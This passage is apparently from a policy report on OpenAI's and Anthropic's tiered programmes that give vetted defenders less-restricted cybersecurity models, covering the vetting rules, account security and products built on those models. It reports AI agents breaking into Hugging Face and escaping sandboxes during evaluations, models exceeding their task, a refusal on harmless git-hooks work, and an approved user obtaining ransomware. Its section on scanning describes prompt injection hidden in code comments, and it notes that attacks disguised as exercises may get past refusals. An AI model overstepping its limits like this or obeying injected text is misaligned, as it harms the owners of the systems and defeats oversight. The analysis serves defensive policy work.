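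Even after these checks, OpenAI largely has to rely on users to say truthfully which systems they have permission to test. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, but this depends on OpenAI knowing what the authorisation covers.

### Relaxed safeguards and retrained models

Blue and Red relax different safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that OpenAI first previewed to a group approved by the US government, normally runs behind separate systems that screen security requests. Blue removes that screening but leaves the model unchanged, so it still refuses what it was trained to refuse. OpenAI could presumably restore the screening for one customer without affecting the others.

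For Red, OpenAI trains a separate version of the model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is GPT-5.6 Sol with further training to find unknown flaws, combine several flaws into one attack and refuse less. Because the reduced refusal is trained into the weights, it applies wherever OpenAI runs the model, though OpenAI can still put classifiers around it.

OpenAI measured the difference with its own set of requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or gaining an administrator's powers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the outer screening made almost no difference on this test because the model's trained refusals stopped the same requests. OpenAI built the test around the kind of work Red is meant for, so it is a poor guide to how much Blue helps with code review or malware analysis.

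Models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests do not always perform better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. By late June, according to OpenAI's chief executive, a full version had the best results yet on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but did worse on an open-ended test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test that uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best within the standard number of steps.

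With the same Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly every advanced request in one test and wrote browser exploits in another. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the benchmark looked like a contained exercise, while the refused requests looked more like real attacks. If so, a dishonest Blue user who disguised an attack as an exercise might get much more help than the 2.0% figure suggests.

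Training also changes which tasks a model will do. One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can give someone access to the owner's accounts. Such a tool is useful to thieves and to testers hired to find out what a thief could take. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both settings of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block for vetted users.

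### Why OpenAI wants to see the user

In April OpenAI warned that access to permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention. It said this applied particularly to third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, their systems and the purpose of a request.

When a model rarely refuses requests, preventing misuse depends more on vetting and monitoring. Under zero data retention, automated checks can still scan each request as it arrives, but OpenAI has few records to search if it later suspects a customer. On a third-party platform, the operator may know who the customer is, while OpenAI may see only the request or nothing at all.

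OpenAI's help pages say that Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention by default, and that customers may not resell the access or build it into products for outsiders. The phrase "by default" allows exceptions, and GPT-6 Cyber came with Private Safety Processing, which is offered to customers who don't want OpenAI to keep their data.

OpenAI soon loosened its limits on platforms. On 11 August, it made both tiers available through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Customers still have to enrol in Daybreak first, so OpenAI can vet them and establish who they are even though Amazon runs the service. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much it can see of what those customers do afterwards.

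Security companies can also use the models on behalf of their clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the approved partner and does not pass directly to the client. This looks like an exception to the general ban on building Daybreak into products. The arrangement lets a small company benefit from a restricted model without holding an account that someone could steal, though OpenAI then depends on the partner to know its clients.

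### Astra and the Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

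OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so the published evidence falls a little short of the definition. OpenAI may have evidence it hasn't published, and it was probably right not to wait for more examples.

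OpenAI released Astra to the public in September despite the rating, after delaying parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether, whereas OpenAI was betting that it could give everyone the model and hold back only its most dangerous abilities.

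The safeguards on the public version have to stop people from using Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out entire attacks on them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, and it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest still got past the trained refusals, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk are in effect on a tier below the ordinary one, with a version that refuses a wider range of security requests.

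OpenAI's checks can interrupt honest users. The company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that the checks might pause long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. Some of the checks are meant to detect the model itself acting without permission. This danger became more evident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. If such a check stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API ends.

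OpenAI gave Astra's advanced security abilities first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. OpenAI says its benchmark results for Astra reflect Blue access, not the default settings, so an approved Blue user would get much of the ability that led to the Critical rating. This makes Blue access a more serious matter than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends Blue as a starting point for most defenders.

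### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the new model to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users, and reports that all approved Red customers should get the model in the following weeks. On the day of the release, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. This rollout resembles the staged release of 2019, except that it took place within a restricted tier.

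OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. On ExploitGym the model scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Most of these figures come from OpenAI alone, but Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead confirmed the Firefox result in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). He added that Firefox had already been tested with several generations of frontier models. Mythos Preview had helped Mozilla fix 271 flaws in the spring, so a defender with access to only one developer's model evidently misses some flaws.

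OpenAI puts as much weight on the model staying within the limits users set. In a test that tempted models to exploit a service outside their task, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its task in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, it never did. However, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying the security news site CyberScoop, reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI devised the original version of the test after the same incident. If the training resembled the test, the model may behave less well in situations its training didn't cover.

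### Broad or narrow admission

OpenAI argued for broad access in April, just after Anthropic had started Glasswing with about 50 organisations. It said that the danger of a cyber-capable model depends on who uses it and how, as well as what it can do. It had seen existing models show stronger abilities when sophisticated software tools gave them more computing time, and concluded that safeguards could not wait for a single future threshold. OpenAI also thought it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria for access, such as identity checks, and hoped to automate them over time.

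OpenAI still writes the criteria, reviews the applications and can turn people down. Its top tier closely resembles Glasswing, with a small group of large companies getting the strongest model first. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about intermediate access. OpenAI gives thousands of individuals and smaller teams something between the public model and the most permissive one, while in April Anthropic offered nothing comparable for Mythos Preview.

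Admitting more people risks letting in more dishonest ones, since later applicants are likely to be less well known than early ones. It also gives thieves more accounts to steal. OpenAI began requiring hardware keys for every individual in September, nearly five months after it started admitting people by the thousand. Individuals with the most permissive models had needed stronger account security since June, but security for the rest of the programme lagged behind its growth.

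Broad access also makes monitoring harder. A developer's staff can know roughly what each of 50 partners is working on and call one when a request looks odd. With thousands of users, they have to rely on automated alerts. Honest security workers set these off constantly because their job is to look for ways to break into systems, so a patient attacker could hide among them fairly easily.

When a developer admits only a few organisations, most defenders go without access while their lead over attackers shrinks. If open-weight models are about seven months behind, a water company that waits six months for access has about one month to use the model before attackers can get a comparable one. Restricting access to a short list also favours organisations the developer already knows, and it did not stop the group that reached Mythos Preview through a supplier.

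Some security researchers think even OpenAI is too strict. According to The Vanguard USA, they told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is stronger for work that open models can already do than for the hardest exploits.

OpenAI's approach seems better for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, as long as Blue users get help with ordinary defence and the model still refuses most requests that go beyond it. The case for giving thousands of people Blue access to Astra is less clear, because wrongly admitting one person could do much more harm. Anthropic's caution makes more sense for Astra, at least until a developer can show that it catches misuse quickly among thousands of accounts.

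Small defenders need money and staff as well as permission. TechCrunch put the cost of OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel at $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA, or roughly $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. Few hospitals or town councils could pay for a search on that scale, or spare the staff to deal with its results. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source projects will have priority, and that the help includes training and technical assistance.

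## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security workers Claude models that block fewer of their requests. It began in April 2026 as a smaller companion to Project Glasswing and absorbed Glasswing on 6 October. Anthropic now runs it in three tiers and publishes most of the entry conditions, so readers can work out what each condition protects against.

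### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the most capable model in the programme under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable is the public version, with safeguards that block requests or limit its performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards, and customers must pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes to use it.

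OpenAI instead trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately to refuse less. Anthropic's method is probably easier to run, since the company can change a customer's settings without training another model. But Fable has all of Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, so anyone who found a reliable way round the safeguards would have something close to Mythos.

The safeguards seem to affect most users little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards affect security workers far more. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

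The programme loosens the cyber safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, but leaves the biology safeguards in place. It covers all three because a model's name is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Anthropic sells Opus to the public as a general model, with safeguards. But on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%.

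Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. Vetting is now probably a bigger obstacle than price for most security teams.

### From one level of access to three

The original programme had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes safeguards that by default blocked prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Approval unblocked only the high-risk dual uses. Anthropic also used both categories for Glasswing.

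Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email dated 2 September, sets out one customer's terms. Anthropic stopped blocking basic penetration testing, red teaming (imitating an attacker to test an organisation's defences) and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward), but only for the uses the customer had described and only on one organisation's account. The blocks still applied if an employee signed in from a personal workspace.

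The programme had a single level of access, so Anthropic had to treat different jobs alike. A hospital analyst studying malware does not need a model that will attack a network, but a penetration tester does. The programme also left out Mythos, which at first only Glasswing members could use for security work. In June Anthropic said it intended to use the programme to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

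The October expansion addressed both problems. Every tier now includes Mythos, and the tiers differ in which requests the safeguards allow. The table below is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking vulnerabilities | Also authorised penetration testing, red teaming, and writing exploits and attack tools | Also authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, and research into the most severe techniques |
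| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only: testing firms, in-house red teams, government red teams | Organisations only, if their work requires high-risk testing of critical systems |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business details; a description of the security work | Also proof of the team's or firm's record, depending on the type of applicant | Proof of authority to test such systems; a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
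| Seats | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Account security | Multi-factor login; API keys that last at most seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks; API keys turned off in Anthropic's Console | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
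| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

In Anthropic's own trial, blocks interrupted 46 of 50 simulated attacks by Opus 5.5 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). An organisation that qualifies for Defense Access gets it while Anthropic considers its application for a higher tier. By default, all three tiers cover only an organisation's work on its own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval to use them for clients. Members must let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring, with some exceptions.

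Anthropic moved Glasswing's members to Specialized Access without requiring new approval for the models they already used. This is somewhat inconsistent with its advice that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access. Some Glasswing members, such as a software maker that mainly repairs its own code, would probably be placed in a lower tier if they applied today.

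### What stays forbidden

Anthropic's usage policy still applies to everyone in the programme. The guide also lists activities that Anthropic prohibits in every tier, among them:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent.

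A Specialized member may therefore test whether an intruder could reach the controls of a power grid, but may not cause a blackout to demonstrate this. Members below that tier may not test such a system at all. Help Net Security reports that under Red Team Access, Anthropic still uses real-time blocks to stop actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems.

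The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only careless criminals, since others can avoid stating their intentions. The remaining bans depend on a classifier detecting the activity or Anthropic's staff noticing it later.

### What applicants have to prove

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to apply under a false name.

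Red Team applicants have to show a record of security work. A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for finding a flaw. A small firm with none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of a recent job.

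An in-house team needs proof that its company has a working security programme, such as an independent security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least 12 months. The team also names its leader, gives its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It shows that its members can do the work through certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

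Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This should stop most people who invent a company. Someone who buys a real but dormant firm might get further, but would still need the credentials. A skilled criminal could have a genuine CVE credit.

### What each security requirement limits

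The account-security rules are mainly meant to stop anyone other than the approved user from using the account. They are stricter in the higher tiers, where a thief could do more with the access.

**Phishing-resistant login.** Many accounts require a password and a code sent by text message. A criminal can collect both through a fake login page and immediately enter them on the real site. SecurityBrief explains that a physical security key checks the website as well as the user before signing in, and that nobody can copy its credentials remotely as they could a password. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* calls such keys one of the strongest defences against phishing. They don't stop an approved person from logging in and handing the laptop to a friend, and malware can sometimes take over a session after login.

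**Short-lived keys.** Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with every request. Anyone who copies the string can use it from anywhere, without a password or security key. An expiry date limits how long a stolen copy works.

An organisation that manages its staff's computers can install security updates, look for malware and lock a stolen laptop. The managed-device rule is meant to keep restricted models off home computers that other people may share. It gives less protection against new kinds of malware that the organisation's tools don't recognise.

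**Outbound network controls** limit which outside addresses a computer can connect to. They make it harder for an intruder to send stolen data out, and they can also contain the model itself. A short list of permitted addresses might have prevented the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic examined in September, provided the list was correct.

Employers can use background checks to avoid giving access to people with a relevant criminal record or a false work history. The checks can't identify someone who has never been caught or who becomes dishonest later.

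Anthropic's customers can divide an account into workspaces, each with its own members and settings. If a company puts the restricted model in a workspace for its six penetration testers, a login stolen from the marketing department won't give access to it. Team plans, which Anthropic sells to smaller groups, can't be divided this way, so everyone on the plan gets Defense Access once Anthropic approves the organisation. A small company with one security specialist may therefore give the model to all its office staff.

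### How long a stolen key works

If a company replaces its API key every seven days and a thief copies the key at a random moment, the stolen key will work for 3.5 days on average and seven at most, unless someone notices sooner. The thief has a 2/7 chance, or about 29%, of getting at least five days, which happens if the key is no more than two days old when copied. If the company replaced the key once a year, the average would be about six months.

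Thefts may be more common early in a key's life, because people often expose a key when they first paste it into a file or a message. A thief who finds it then will have nearly the full week to use it. Expiry works best against thieves who find a key long after it was exposed, since a key in a month-old file will have expired.

Key expiry works much less well against someone who is ready to use the key immediately. Given what Mythos Preview did on the simulated company network, 3.5 days could be plenty. Malware still on the company's computer can steal the replacement key too, and a dishonest employee can pass on a new one every week. The thief also keeps any exploit obtained before the key expires.

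### The rules due on 15 December

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login, as the two higher tiers already do, and will no longer allow API keys. Anthropic's guide is slightly inconsistent about the keys. One passage rules out only "static or long-lived" keys, but the instructions for the Console, the website where customers manage API access, rule out API keys altogether.

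Anthropic recommends that members switch to Workload Identity Federation, which lets a program prove its identity through a system the member's company already uses, such as its cloud provider, and receive a temporary credential. The company then doesn't have to store a lasting secret that a thief could copy. A stolen credential works only until it expires, but an intruder who controlled the computer could still request new ones, so the company also has to protect the machine.

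The new rules don't apply to everyone, because Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an October version of the guide, promised existing members that they could keep using their current models under their current terms and security requirements. This is fair to customers who planned around those terms, but it leaves some accounts with loosened safeguards and older security requirements.

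### Enforced rules and promises

Anthropic's software enforces some of these requirements. Until 15 December, a Defense workspace in the Console accepts only keys that expire within seven days. Red Team and Specialized workspaces stay inactive until the customer turns API keys off. Customers also can't give the default workspace restricted access, so they have to choose deliberately who gets it.

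The Console counts seats in the two higher tiers as well. Every administrator uses one, so a company with 20 administrators has only five Specialized seats left for its testers. If the company goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it removes someone. These rules give companies a good reason to have fewer administrators, whose accounts are especially valuable to a thief.

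Applicants only formally declare that they meet other requirements, such as organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks. Red Team applicants declare that they replace API keys every seven days, but the Console has a stricter requirement that they turn the keys off. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, though the declaration may also be meant to cover other ways of connecting.

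A company could lose its access for making a false declaration, but only if somebody discovers it. Carelessness is probably more common than lying. A manager may truthfully declare in October that every tester uses a company laptop, and in January a new tester may use a personal one because the company's hasn't arrived. Anthropic's software would immediately block an expired key, but it might not detect the personal laptop.

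Some of the attested rules are hard for software to check, such as whether an employer ran a proper background check. Device checks are more practical, since many companies already block logins from computers they don't manage, and Anthropic could ask for proof of that setting. Some in-house teams submit independent certificates, which help a little because an outside auditor has looked at the company's controls, but other teams can qualify without them.

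### Complaints from practitioners

The most common frustration with such safeguards is that they block harmless work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code blocked the question as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy. The error message invited him to apply to the programme and suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued.

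Anthropic approved Helton a few days later. Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him, even though his approval excluded it. He concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust" and that the ban was more of a suggestion than a control. This was one person's experience in April, and Anthropic has since changed both the models and the tiers. But it shows why a list of forbidden activities isn't good evidence of what a model will refuse.

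Helton compares the programme to American banks' know-your-customer rules, which can hold a bank responsible for what its customers do with their money. Deliberately ignoring the signs is no defence. He wonders whether Anthropic is partly trying to protect itself from lawsuits over attacks that its models speed up, and whether weak checks would help it in court. His doubt about weak checks seems reasonable, though a company can want both to protect itself legally and to prevent attacks.

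Anthropic said in July that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. The September approval email offered a form for reporting such blocks, and the current guide repeats the warning about them. These are sensible answers for users who can wait, but a form won't much help a team that is responding to a break-in and needs the model to work at once.

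Decisions can also be hard to understand from outside. In October Anthropic listed factors that might count against an organisation:

- its main business isn't defensive
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does
- a government might compel it to share its access, or someone might divert the capabilities
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

The list gave rejected applicants possible reasons for their rejection, but not the one that had decided their own case. A later version of the guide omits the list and says that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but it is difficult to know what to strengthen without a reason. Anthropic may be right to keep some details private, because a full explanation would also help a dishonest applicant prepare a better application. But it could usually tell an applicant that a document was missing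 or a name didn't match without revealing much. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. RUSI's question about what people can do when a developer turns them away applies here too, since they can mostly only ask the same company again.

The tiers also exclude some skilled people, since independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their record. The old single level allowed basic penetration testing, so a researcher who joined before October may find that the newer models block work that the older ones allow. Anthropic answers that individuals can apply for Defense Access, which includes checking vulnerabilities and bug bounty research.

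Excluding individuals is defensible, since a lone researcher has no employer to supervise them, manage their laptop or close their account. But it is odd that a testing firm can support its application with one recent CVE credit when a researcher with 50 credits in their own name can't apply at all. If that researcher registered a company and earned the next credit in its name, they might meet the evidence rule without becoming more trustworthy, though they would still have to satisfy the other security requirements and Anthropic might turn them down. A better rule would let individuals with long public records apply for a limited form of Red Team Access, perhaps restricted to test machines that Anthropic or a trusted partner controls.

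## Restricted models inside other companies' products and clouds

A hospital or water company may need a restricted model's help but have no staff who could pass the vetting or use the model well. Such organisations usually buy security products from other companies. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published on 21 August 2026, Anthropic said that security companies would build the model into these products. Customers would get the results but no access to the model itself. On the same day, Anthropic began running Claude Security, its own code-scanning product, on Mythos 5.

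### Why limited outputs should lower the risk

Anthropic argues that a restricted model is most dangerous when a malicious user can steer it. Someone with direct access can ask for an exploit, read the refusal and try another wording. A customer whose product returns only a patch or a security alert cannot enter such a request, and learns much less from a failed attempt.

In the earlier formula, vetting lowers the share of dishonest users (p), while limiting the output lowers the harm each can do (H). If a limited output cut that harm from a thousand times the benefit of honest use to ten times, the developer could tolerate about one dishonest user in eleven instead of one in a thousand. Anthropic's *Claude Security* says customers can run Mythos scans without Cyber Verification Program access, and the lower harm helps explain why. The harm figures used here are only illustrative, and Anthropic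 gives no estimate of how far the harm falls.

Limiting outputs also makes a product less useful to honest users. A penetration tester who needs a working exploit to prove a flaw is real can't get one from a product that only suggests patches, and still has to apply for direct access.

### One scan from customer to model and back

Suppose a hospital pays a security company to scan the software that handles its patient records. The security company is the intermediary, and its product runs on a restricted model. A typical scan would go roughly like this:

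| Step | Who can instruct the model | Who sees its raw output | Where abuse could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital connects its code and describes its systems | The hospital, but only through the text it supplies | Nobody yet | A customer submits code it has no right to scan |
| The security company's product sends the code to the model with fixed instructions | The security company | Nobody yet | A dishonest employee, or a thief with the company's credentials, sends other instructions |
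| The model searches the code for flaws | The security company, though text in the code may influence the model | The security company's systems, and the developer or cloud provider if it keeps records | Someone has hidden hostile instructions in the code |
| The product turns the output into findings and patches | The security company | The security company's systems | The product passes on more than it should |
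| The hospital reads the findings and decides what to repair | Nobody; the scan is over | The hospital sees only the finished result | Someone uses a finding to attack systems that still have the flaw |

In this arrangement, the security company still has direct access to the model. Anyone who steals its credentials can bypass the hospital's limited interface and instruct the model directly. This is a realistic worry, because the April group reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's access. However, there are far fewer accounts to protect than if every hospital had its own.

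### Claude Security as an example

Claude Security is the best-documented product of this kind. Anthropic is both the developer and the operator, so the customer deals with only one company. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the product is in public beta for organisations on its Enterprise plan. A customer can connect up to eight repositories, where programmers store their code. Claude reads the code, writes a threat model (a description of who might attack the software and how) and searches for flaws. It then reviews its findings in several stages before the customer sees them.

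Customers can't prompt Mythos, but they can influence it by editing the threat model and adding documents about their systems. Claude uses these to decide what to flag and how serious it is. A hospital might explain, for example, that nobody outside its building can reach a certain server. The product's chat window runs on another model, which the customer chooses from those its organisation allows. "Limited output" therefore means that the customer can provide input but can't change the task.

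When a customer decides to fix a flaw, a button opens Claude Code, which uses the models the organisation already has, so a Mythos scan doesn't give the customer access to Mythos there. A person must also review and approve every patch before anyone applies it. This review protects the hospital from a bad patch that breaks its records system, but it does little against misuse, since an attacker has no reason to apply the patch.

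Anthropic also offers a plugin that runs similar scans inside the customer's own Claude Code session, on the models the customer already has. If the customer uses Fable, the public version of Mythos, its cyber safeguards may flag parts of a scan, and Claude Code then normally passes the request to an Opus model. Consistent with Anthropic's argument, unvetted customers can use the restricted model through the product that Anthropic operates, but the public safeguards stay in place in the plugin, which customers can direct themselves.

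The terms allow customers to scan only code that they own and have all the necessary rights to scan. They may not scan open-source projects that aren't part of their company's codebase. To connect a GitHub repository, an owner has to install Anthropic's app there, and for repositories elsewhere, the customer supplies an address and an access token. These steps show only that the customer controls a copy of the code, and anyone can copy an open-source project. Anthropic's guide describes no technical check of ownership. A hands-on review, Classmethod's *I tried doing vulnerability scanning, detection, and remediation all in one go*, asks readers to confirm for themselves that their targets are within the permitted scope.

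Someone who ignored the rule would still need an Enterprise plan and a premium seat, and would have to pay for the computing. They would also leave records, because Claude Security doesn't support zero data retention. This would deter a casual attacker more than a criminal who had taken over an employee's account at a large company.

### What a finding gives away

Anthropic says that Claude Security returns detailed findings, not the model's raw output. Each finding covers the flaw's location, how an attacker would reach and exploit it, the conditions an attack would need, and the damage it could do. It may also include a diagram of the attack path.

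An engineer needs most of this information to decide whether to take a system offline immediately. An attacker would want the same information, so the answer raises the same problem as the two identical requests. The attacker still has to build the exploit, and even GPT-6 Cyber often fails at that. A finding is therefore much less useful to a novice than to a skilled attacker, who might otherwise spend weeks looking for the flaw.

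A tool that returned only patches, without the explanation, would make attackers do more work, but it couldn't hide the flaw completely. Attackers have long compared software before and after an update to work out what the update fixed.

The danger depends heavily on who else runs the code. If only the hospital uses its records program, a flaw can be used only against that hospital, which can fix it as soon as it reads the report. But a customer that finds a flaw in an open-source component learns how to attack every company that uses it, and there may be thousands. The ownership rule doesn't prevent this, since it allows customers to scan open-source code that is part of their own software.

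Commercial services already produce this kind of information. Palo Alto Networks offers one built on Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber and some open-weight models. The service tests customers' own and third-party applications, and confirms that an attack would work end to end. The company says that more than two-thirds of the exposures it found in third-party applications during customer assessments had no entry in the public CVE catalogue. Some of these may have been customers' configuration mistakes. The rest would be flaws that could affect other users of the same software, who might not know about them.

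If a product finds a flaw in shared code, it could send the full details to the maintainers first and give the customer a temporary defence until a patch is ready. This would protect the customer while delaying the explanation an attacker wants, though a clever attacker might infer part of the flaw from the defence. Palo Alto Networks sells a similar temporary defence, called a virtual patch.

Findings can also spread outside the product. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security* explains how to export them as files and send notices of new ones to messaging and task-tracking tools such as Slack and Jira. A program can also fetch findings with a personal access token that has the same permissions as its owner. These features help engineers fix flaws, but they also mean that a thief may be able to read about a company's unpatched flaws without accessing Mythos.

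### Hostile text in the scanned code

A scanner has to read material its operator didn't write, and a language model can mistake text in that material for an instruction. Deliberately planting such text is called prompt injection. In a code scan, the text could be in a code comment or in a document the customer uploads.

An outsider who contributes to an open-source project could hide instructions in the code that make the scanner ignore a flaw or suggest a repair that introduces another. A customer could also hide instructions in its own code to try to get an exploit in the report. A fixed output format makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because the explanations in a finding are free text.

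Human approval helps against some of these attacks. A careful engineer may notice that a suggested patch weakens a login check, but can't review a finding that never appeared. Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can return different results, so a missing finding would also be hard to notice. For its plugin, Anthropic recommends running older kinds of security tools alongside the scan. Many of these apply fixed rules, so a comment claiming the code is safe wouldn't change their results. They would be a useful backup for the managed product as well.

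Anthropic and its partners also depend on the model to keep to its task. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the latest Mythos was less prone to breaking out of closed test environments. This is encouraging, but a model that stays in its environment could still follow hostile instructions in a code comment.

In the August announcement, Anthropic said that it and its partners had "abuse prevention measures" to keep the model within its intended scope, but it didn't name them or report any test of them. A good test would be fairly simple to design. Anthropic could hire outside attackers to pose as customers and count how often they got a working exploit, hid a planted flaw from the scanner or scanned code they didn't own. The argument for limited outputs is plausible, and its central claim about steering is probably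 right, but without figures like these it is hard to say how much risk remains.

### Three kinds of external use

Members of the Cyber Verification Program need separate approval for external use, which means doing security work for customers or giving them a product that does it. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

| | Managed service | Constrained product | Unconstrained product |
|---|---|---|---|
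| Who directs the model | The security company's staff | The security company's product, for defensive work only | Often the customer |
| What the customer receives | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | A defined result, without the raw output | Possibly the model's own answers |
| What an applicant provides | How the service runs, who operates the model and what customers get | What the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it | Nothing yet |
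| Data retention | Required, since exemptions cover only internal use | Required | Not announced |
| Status | Open to applications | Open to applications for Defense Access, the programme's lowest tier | Not yet available |

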